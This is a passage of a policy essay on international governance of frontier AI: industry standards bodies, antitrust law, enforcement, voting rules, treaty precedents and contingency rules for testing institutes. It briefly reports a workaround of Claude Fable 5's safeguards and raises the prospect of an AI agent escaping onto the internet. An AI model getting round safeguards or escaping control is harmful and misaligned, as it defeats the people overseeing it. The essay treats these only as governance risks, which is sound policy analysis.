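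Hassabis would exempt small developers unless they built a frontier model. This protects most of them, but the board would set the threshold for what counts as a frontier model. The largest companies could lower it to burden a rival that was catching up, or raise it to exempt their own cheaper models from testing. A published formula would help, such as one that tied the threshold to the score of the tenth-best model on the benchmarks, so that nobody could move it to catch or spare one company.

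Once open-source developers publish a model's weights, they can't withdraw the model or repair everyone's copy, so tests before release matter more for them than for a company that keeps control of its model. They would also struggle to follow rules that assume this control, such as a duty to fix a flaw in every copy within a week. The Authority would need rules that suit both kinds of release.

### Would Meta join?

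Meta has so far stayed out of the plan. Zuckerberg opposed a government-backed body, but Meta signed the White House accord, which commits it to an external auditor. According to 李, the planners expected Meta and many open-source developers to fall outside the first round of evaluations because it was unclear what counts as a frontier model. Their models could be included later if they reached the threshold.

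Zuckerberg argues that companies already have strong incentives to proceed safely. This is partly true, because a company whose model causes a disaster will lose customers and face lawsuits. But those losses can't exceed what the company is worth, and the harm to everyone else could be far larger. His argument therefore works much better for faults that mostly hurt a company's own customers than for a model that helps someone attack a hospital that isn't a customer.

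If Meta stayed out permanently, it could release models while members waited for their tests, which would give members a reason to leave. The Authority could ease this pressure by keeping its tests short and running most of them during training, so that membership rarely delayed the release of a safe model. These changes wouldn't help when a model failed, which is when a company would have the most to gain from leaving.

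### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. The companies' legal risk depends on what they agree to do. Sharing a warning about a faulty test environment is fairly safe because the warning contains no information about prices or products. A common test is also fairly safe if each company decides for itself what to do with its result. An agreement that no company will release a model until every company has passed is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat promises to slow development as agreements to restrict output or innovation.

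The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies only partial protection. If they register a joint research project, they can still face an antitrust lawsuit, but if they lose, they owe actual damages instead of three times that amount. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this uncertainty may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint testing, and looks for ways to permit it without giving up the core principles of competition law.

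In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes it as permission for rivals to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

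These critics have a good case against a broad waiver. Rivals who meet privately to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily form a real cartel. But most of the Authority's proposed tasks don't require such a meeting. Congress could write a waiver that covers test methods, incident reports and auditor standards but excludes prices, customers and release dates. Officials could also attend the meetings and publish the minutes.

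Government supervision would also help here. In 1975 the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to fixed commission rates at the New York Stock Exchange, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. So when the three companies dropped federal oversight from their plan, they lost a possible legal defence for punishing one another, as well as an outside check on their honesty.

### What if a company fails the test?

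Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the Authority's enforcement powers have not been set out. Even without legal backing, it could use escalating penalties like those Elinor Ostrom found in lasting commons. It could first warn a company privately, then publish the result, withdraw the company's certificate and finally expel it.

These penalties depend on people outside the Authority. An expelled company could keep selling its model, and would suffer only if customers, insurers or public buyers required a certificate. The members could write fines into their contract with the Authority, but the fines would have to be very large. If releasing a model a month early is worth 300 million dollars and the Authority catches half of those who break the rules, a company still gains on average by breaking them unless the fine is more than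 600 million. A company that expects such a fine might not sign the contract.

Several supporters of common standards have concluded that the law must eventually require them. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called for a clear plan to make Hassabis's voluntary scheme mandatory and for independent audits to check whether companies meet the standards.

李 reports that someone who has worked with the Frontier Model Forum thinks companies and politicians sometimes create a new body mainly to answer public concern. Even Amodei, whose company is helping to plan the Authority, wrote in November that voluntary steps are not enough without legislation, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

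### Adding governments and the public

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) responds to the proposal Hassabis made at the June summit, before the three companies planned a body of their own. It recommends that the G7 accept the offer with two changes. Governments and civil society should help write the standards, and companies should have to follow them.

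Brookings offers two precedents from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering. It blacklists countries that ignore them, which makes foreign banks wary of doing business there. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets rules for how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them.

Basel is a good model for a federated safety body. Its members agree on a common rule and each enforces it at home under its own laws, so the central body needs no enforcement powers. An AI version could start with two or three willing governments that made passing the Authority's tests a condition of sale in their markets. A company that refused to join the Authority would still have to pass the tests to sell there. The requirement would also apply to foreign developers, although Kahn points out that it would miss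 a model that a government built for its own military.

Brookings also wants the standards to cover much more than safety, including access to computing power and fair treatment of companies that build on other firms' models. Safety rules that ignored these problems could strengthen the largest companies, but a body that had to settle all of them before agreeing on a test for biological weapons would move slowly. It would be better to leave market conduct to competition authorities, which already have the powers and experience to handle it.

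| | Standards Authority plan | Brookings | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards? | A body that the companies set up | Companies and civil society, with governments overseeing the process | A body with no industry money behind its definitions |
| Who makes companies comply? | Nobody so far | Governments | Agreements that tie funding to access, within a system that the government helps to design |
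| What do the standards cover? | Testing, incidents, auditors and voluntary promises | Technical matters and market conduct | Dangerous abilities, and effects on rights such as privacy |

### What small developers would need

Seats would give small developers little influence if votes were proportional to payment. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each paid 32 percent of the budget and all the small developers together paid 4 percent. Any two of the large companies would have a majority, and the small developers' votes could never change a result.

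One vote per seat works better, as long as the public members have a majority. For example, an eleven-member board that needs six votes to decide could give six seats to public members, such as technical experts, allied governments and public-interest groups, and five to the industry. If the largest companies hold all five industry seats, they need to persuade only one public member to win a vote. If they hold three and small developers hold two, the largest companies need three public members whenever the small developers disagree with them. Giving small developers two seats therefore makes the board considerably harder to capture, even though they can't pass anything by themselves.

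The small developers should choose their own representatives, as small brokerage firms do at FINRA. Otherwise the large companies could fill the seats with friendly start-ups. One of the two seats should go to open-source developers, because they face different problems. The rules should also exclude companies that a large member partly owns, and perhaps those that depend on one for most of their computing power.

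They also need protection on particular decisions:

| Decision | Protection for small developers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fees and the cost of tests | Fees in proportion to revenue; any other formula needs the consent of at least one of their two members | The large companies could otherwise price them out |
| The threshold for a frontier model | A published formula and 30 days to object, but no veto | A veto could keep a dangerous model from being tested |
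| Test methods and software | Free access to everything that isn't secret | They can find problems before they pay for a review |
| A failed test | A quick appeal to reviewers with no ties to any developer | A wrong result could bankrupt a company with one product |

If fees were 0.02 percent of revenue, the developer that earns 20 million dollars would pay 4,000 dollars for its review instead of 2 million, and the large companies would cover most of the difference. They might reasonably object to subsidising a competitor, but they would benefit because an accident with a small company's model could lead to strict new laws for all of them.

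## Could a federated safety body stop a dangerous model?

A failed test protects people only if someone can keep the model out of use. In June 2026 the US government showed how fast a state can do this to a company on its territory. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon said it had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 that would give users the abilities of the more powerful Mythos 5. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for its customers. The ban ended on 30 June. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on releases and report malicious use, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

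Amazon found a possible danger, but the parties disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic called the workaround simple and pointed out that other public models had similar ones. The US government decided to act anyway and enforced its decision through export law. Users abroad lost access to the models because of a decision by a government they hadn't elected. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that European leaders asked the United States to share its best models at the G7 summit a few days later. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reported that President Macron was glad American officials had recognised the danger but called the ban "strictly nationalist."

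A federated body could do some of this jointly, but not all of it:

| Step | What members can share | What depends on national law |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a danger | Test software, private questions, staff, incident reports | Access to an unreleased model, if the company refuses |
| Agreeing on it | A common threshold, repeat tests, a vote on the evidence | Permission to pass on secret details |
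| Deciding to act | A joint recommendation, or a promise by each government to follow the body's finding | Any order that binds a company |
| Enforcing the decision | Warnings, and bans that each member imposes in its own market | Stopping the developer, or switching off computers on a country's soil |

If a company in country A runs its model on chips in country C, C's government could order the data centre to stop the job even if A's government did nothing. The company could move the work elsewhere, but that takes time. If the weights are already public, the body's members can only warn people and help them repair the systems that the model might attack.

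Members will agree faster if they decide what counts as dangerous before they test anything. For example, they could decide that a model is dangerous if it breaks into three of five simulated company networks without help. Otherwise, they will start arguing about the threshold when a specific company already has a product to sell.

### One authority or many?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew lessons for AI from the history of other international regimes. A central authority has more political power. The World Trade Organization's rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking them. Without such an authority, treaties can work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, although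 these gases strongly warm the climate. Governments took nearly three decades to agree to correct this. Taking part in one organisation also costs less than taking part in a dozen, which matters most to poor countries and small campaign groups.

Cihon and colleagues first argue against centralisation on the grounds that it is slow. Governments spent three years negotiating the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which then took another eight to come into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a round of tariff cuts, whereas the round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months. Cihon and colleagues expect AI negotiations to be especially hard because a few states hold most of the technology and companies know more about it than governments do.

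A central body may also be brittle. Lobbyists have only one institution to influence, and an ineffective institution can block better ones for years. Spreading authority across several forums gives only partial protection against lobbying, since a rich company can send people to every meeting and a small one can't. Strict rules also conflict with wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement left out most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

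Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of institutions matters more than their number. They think an adaptable body with a limited, coherent set of tasks could do well, but a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. Their examples illustrate the trade-offs but don't measure how often each occurs.

Separating the four steps makes much of the dispute easier to resolve. Several testers are better than one at finding dangers, provided they make different mistakes. Enforcement will stay with the few governments that have developers or large data centres on their soil unless they give it up, and none has offered to. The choice between one authority and many is therefore about the two middle steps, which determine who declares a model too dangerous and who must then act.

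### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, have proposed public authorities with very different reach, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Amodei wants a US federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Altman wants a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries that didn't comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

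Amodei's agency would cover all four steps, but only for companies that American law can reach. It would also leave other countries in the position they were in last June, when Washington decided on its own grounds and timetable. Altman's forum would reach further, because many governments want American models. But the threat of losing access to those models would not deter a country that builds its own, and other members could hardly use it against the United States.

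Finland and Norway, which mostly use frontier models rather than build them, have also called for international oversight. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for common standards and shared incident reports. It also asks members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds. Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

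Reports give different numbers of signatories because the call stayed open. At its launch on 21 September it had 22 signatures, from 21 leaders of 20 countries (two were from Finland) and the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. By mid-October more than 30 countries had signed, according to an essay by Konstantinos Komaitis. The figure of 31 in Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* is the number of countries whose leaders attended a follow-up meeting online on 28 October, not the number of signatories.

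The call doesn't bind anyone, create an agency or define the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the European Union and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing laws, including those against hacking. He is right that governments should start with existing law, since the law that stopped Fable 5 was already in force. But existing law helps only where a government wants to use it, and a country with no developers may have nothing to enforce.

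The Paris Declaration of 9 November was the first of these texts that companies also signed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) reproduces Canada's list, which has six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

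The declaration leaves enforcement to each country. Its signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, and those authorities oversee them. Developers promise to have ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. This is valuable because a model can do harm before its release, and a company that has practised a shutdown can obey an order in minutes. But the declaration gives nobody outside the company the right to demand a shutdown. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties.

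Britain hopes to turn similar principles into an agreement among the G20 group of the largest economies. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check on them, and the technology should benefit the public. Britain also offers other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute.

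The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute told Burnham it had no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be good enough for much more capable systems. Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait for the summit. The best reason to try the G20 is that it includes both the United States and China. Because it works by consensus, having both as members is also the main reason to expect a vague text.

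### Komaitis's case for a network

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports most of the Finnish and Norwegian call but doubts that it should lead to a new global institution. Komaitis wants governments to build AI-testing expertise in many countries and connect it in much the same way as the internet's separate registries and response teams.

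Komaitis's strongest argument is that a government that can't test a model has to rely on the company that made it, or on another country's assessment. A researcher in Nairobi may also notice failures in local languages or public services that a tester in Silicon Valley would miss, as the reviewers did in the Network's joint exercises. To help institutes work together, Komaitis asks for common standards for tests and reports, safe channels for sensitive information, accreditation of institutes that can handle frontier systems, and controlled access to models.

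The internet comparison is weakest at the fourth step. A response team that learns of a security hole can usually repair its own network, but an institute that learns of a dangerous model in another country can't repair the model or switch it off. Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. His network would therefore be a good way to find dangers, agree on them and give governments better grounds for action, but a government with the necessary legal authority would still have to act.

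### Can anyone bind both the United States and China?

Neither the United States nor China has accepted an outside authority over its developers. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The same month, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). China proposed its own international organisation in July. Premier Li Qiang combined common rules with a promise of broad access to the technology, especially for poorer countries, according to Sonntagsblatt's *Warum wir eine globale Kontrollinstanz für Künstliche Intelligenz brauchen*.

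A global standards body could enforce little without the American and Chinese governments, and many analysts think it would achieve little overall. But an institute in Singapore or Canada can still find a flaw that American and Chinese developers both want to fix.

Voting rules would matter much less to the two powers than whether each could see what the other was doing. Suppose both agree to pause a certain kind of training, and a country that secretly continues gains an advantage worth 10. If the other side finds out, the agreement collapses and the cheat loses 15. On average, a country gains by cheating unless the chance of discovery is above two-thirds (10 ÷ 15). Inspectors who could detect four violations in five would therefore make the agreement worth keeping, while inspectors who could detect only half would not, even if the votes and promises were the same.

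A narrow agreement is therefore more likely than a common regulator. At the United Nations, Amodei suggested an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which neither the United States nor China has much to gain from opposing. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs also sees reciprocal risk reduction as a pragmatic starting point for the great powers. The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety. The two countries could begin by agreeing to warn each other when an AI agent escapes onto the open internet. Both would want such warnings, and the agreement would not require them to let foreigners stop a training run.

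### Lists instead of police

International finance has a way of putting pressure on governments that doesn't depend on a world police force. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the body against money laundering that Brookings offered as a precedent, has about 40 members and can't fine anyone. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its 40 recommendations. A country goes through the process like this:

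1. Officials from other countries read its laws, visit, and check whether its banks, police and courts apply them.
2. The members discuss the findings and publish a report.
3. A country with serious gaps normally has a year to work on them.
4. If it hasn't done enough, the FATF may put it on a public "grey list" and agree a plan of repairs with it.
5. The worst cases go on a blacklist, and the FATF calls on other countries to protect themselves, for example by limiting business with the country's banks.

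Most of the pressure comes from private banks. In the IMF paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 emerging and developing countries and estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. Grey-listed countries often have other troubles, so the listing may not have caused the whole fall. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Julia Morse (2019) found that listed countries were more likely to change their laws to comply.

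Better laws haven't clearly stopped money laundering. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the whole system has an effect of less than 0.1 percent on criminal finances. Any such figure is rough because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. The lists seem to have done much more to get laws passed than to catch launderers.

The lists have also been unfair. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, and none of them was a member. Its rich members did not clearly have better controls. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* (2014) describes how researchers posed as consultants and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up anonymous companies. Firms in tax havens demanded proof of identity more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States, which has never been on the list. Iceland, a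 rich member, was listed from 2019 to 2020, but it is small. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and gave the poorest countries more time.

An AI body could copy the peer review without much difficulty. Reviewers from other members would ask whether a government has the legal power to stop a release, whether its officials can reach a developer at night, and whether they have ever practised stopping one. A review could find gaps before an accident happened, while the country still had time to fix them.

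The lists would be harder to copy because they work through banks that depend on one another. A government that hosts frontier developers needs foreign approval much less than a small country needs foreign banks, so a list of countries would again hurt weak countries most. Listing developers that refuse tests or ignore findings would be fairer. Insurers, cloud companies and public buyers in many countries could then decline to deal with those developers, whatever their home governments thought.

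### Five rules for the four institutes

The four institutes can't change great-power politics, but they can decide in advance what to do when something goes wrong. Five kinds of rule would help them to different degrees in three likely emergencies:

| Rule | D finds a danger in a model built in A's territory | A leaves with 45 percent of the funds | A member leaks a test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member can trigger a review | Keeps A from burying the finding | Little use | Lets a member raise a suspicion about a partner |
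| Emergency vote | Confirms the finding within days | Can freeze new spending | Can keep accounts locked after the first 72 hours |
| Graduated penalties | Can affect A's institute, but not the company | Weak, because A no longer wants what the others could withhold | Give the member a reason to confess |
| Notice period | No use | Gives the others time to adjust | No use once the questions are out |
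| Reserve fund | Pays for repeat tests | Covers part of the gap | Pays for new questions |

### D finds a danger in A's territory

Suppose D discovers that a model from a company in A's country will help users attack hospital networks if they ask in D's language. A may be reluctant to accept this about one of the country's largest employers, so D should be able to open a review by itself.

Letting any one institute start a review will produce false alarms. On the earlier figures, at least one of the four institutes will wrongly fail a safe model 34 percent of the time, so 20 safe models a year would lead to about seven unnecessary reviews. If three institutes had to raise the alarm independently, there would be about one unnecessary review every 14 years. But at the earlier miss rate of 10 percent, that rule would also let through about 5 percent of dangerous models, against 0.01 percent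 when one institute is enough. It would do even worse in D's case, because nobody else tests in D's language. Catching more dangerous models justifies seven short reviews a year.

To confirm D's finding, the other institutes would repeat its test, and all four would vote within 48 hours. Each would have one vote, and three votes would be needed. A would keep its vote because it may know the model best, but B, C and D could confirm the danger without it. If A doesn't answer in time, two votes from the other three should be enough. Otherwise, A could help the company by staying silent, because B or C alone could then block the finding.

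The joint decision ends there, and the rest depends on A's government. The founding agreement could oblige A's institute to hand over the finding within a day and publish the government's answer within a week. A government may think harder about leaving the model on sale if it has to explain that choice in public. The published version should leave out anything that would teach readers to carry out the attack.

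If A's government refuses to act, the other three could ban the model from their own markets, assuming their laws allow it. Suppose the company earns 70 a month in A's country and 30 in the other three together, and repairing the model would take it off sale everywhere for two months and cost 200. The ban costs the company 30 a month, so for more than six months it loses less by refusing than by making the repair. If the other three markets brought in 60 of the 100, the ban would cost more than the repair in under four months. Even that is slow if people are already using the model against hospitals, and a sales ban in B doesn't stop an attack from a server in A. The finding's most immediate benefit to B, C and D is a few days' warning to protect their own hospitals.

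### A leaves

A pays 36 of the cluster's annual budget of 80. A reserve fund is the obvious protection against losing that money, but it would fill slowly. If the institutes put in 5 percent of the budget each year, they would save 4 a year and need nine years to cover one year without A.

The two-year notice period suggested earlier would help more, since A would pay another 72 before it left. But it only works if A keeps its promise, and the four have no court that could make A pay. Each institute could therefore deposit one year's contribution in an account outside its own country when it joins, and lose the deposit if it leaves without notice. A would deposit 36 and D 8. If an institute left suddenly, the others would keep a year of its contributions without having to sue.

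They could also sell A's guaranteed 320,000 chip-hours. If universities or other institutes wanted them, selling at the cluster's average cost would bring in 25.6 a year, about 70 percent of the missing money. The others should pay A for its part of the machine in instalments, because a single large payment would fall due when they had least to spare.

The machine is in A's building, so the agreement must require A to keep it running during the notice period and then let the others move it. Without A, B would hold 30 of the remaining 55 votes, or 54.5 percent, enough to decide anything that needs a simple weighted majority. Requiring at least two institutes to support every decision would prevent this, and the four should adopt that rule while B still doesn't know whether it will ever benefit.

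Money can't replace A's access to the companies in its territory. If those companies deal only with A, then B, C and D will lose early access to the companies' models as soon as A leaves. The three should sign their own agreements with the companies while relations are still good, although the dispute over British access to American models showed that A's government might override even those agreements.

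### A member leaks a test set

Only B and C can read the private questions. Suppose a new model does surprisingly well on them and A suspects a leak. The members could find the source more easily if B's and C's versions each included 20 questions that the other lacked. A model that normally gets half of such questions right has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting at least 19 out of 20 by luck. If the new model does that on C's 20 questions and gets only 10 right on B's, the leak almost certainly involves C's version. Someone other than C may still have leaked it, such as a company that kept the questions after running them on its own servers, so C should have a chance to respond before anyone punishes it.

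Automatic expulsion for any leak would encourage members to hide their leaks. Let *r* be the penalty for a leak that a member reports, *h* the penalty for a hidden leak that the other members discover, and *q* the chance that they discover it. A member that thinks only about penalties will report the leak if *r* is less than *q* × *h*. If both penalties are expulsion, hiding the leak has the lower expected penalty unless discovery is certain. If the others would discover one hidden leak in five, the penalty for a hidden leak has to be more than five times the penalty for a reported one.

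| What the member did | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Leaked by accident and reported it within a day | Helps to write new questions, and can't read them until it passes a security audit |
| Leaked by accident and reported it late | Pays for all the new questions, and can't read them for a year |
| Hid the leak until others found it | Pays for all the new questions, can't read them for five years, and loses its vote on tests for two |
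| Sold the questions or gave them away on purpose | Expulsion, if the other three agree |

The first penalty should apply automatically, so that a member can report a mistake without facing a hearing. For the other penalties, an outside arbitrator should decide what happened before the members vote, because A might be tempted to call C's accident deliberate if C had just opposed A over the budget.

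None of this makes the old questions secret again, and new ones may take months to write. B and C should therefore write a second set at the start and keep it off every company's servers. The second set would cost roughly as much as the first, but with it the institutes could resume testing within days of a leak. They could also use a few of its questions to check any model whose score on the first set looked suspiciously high.
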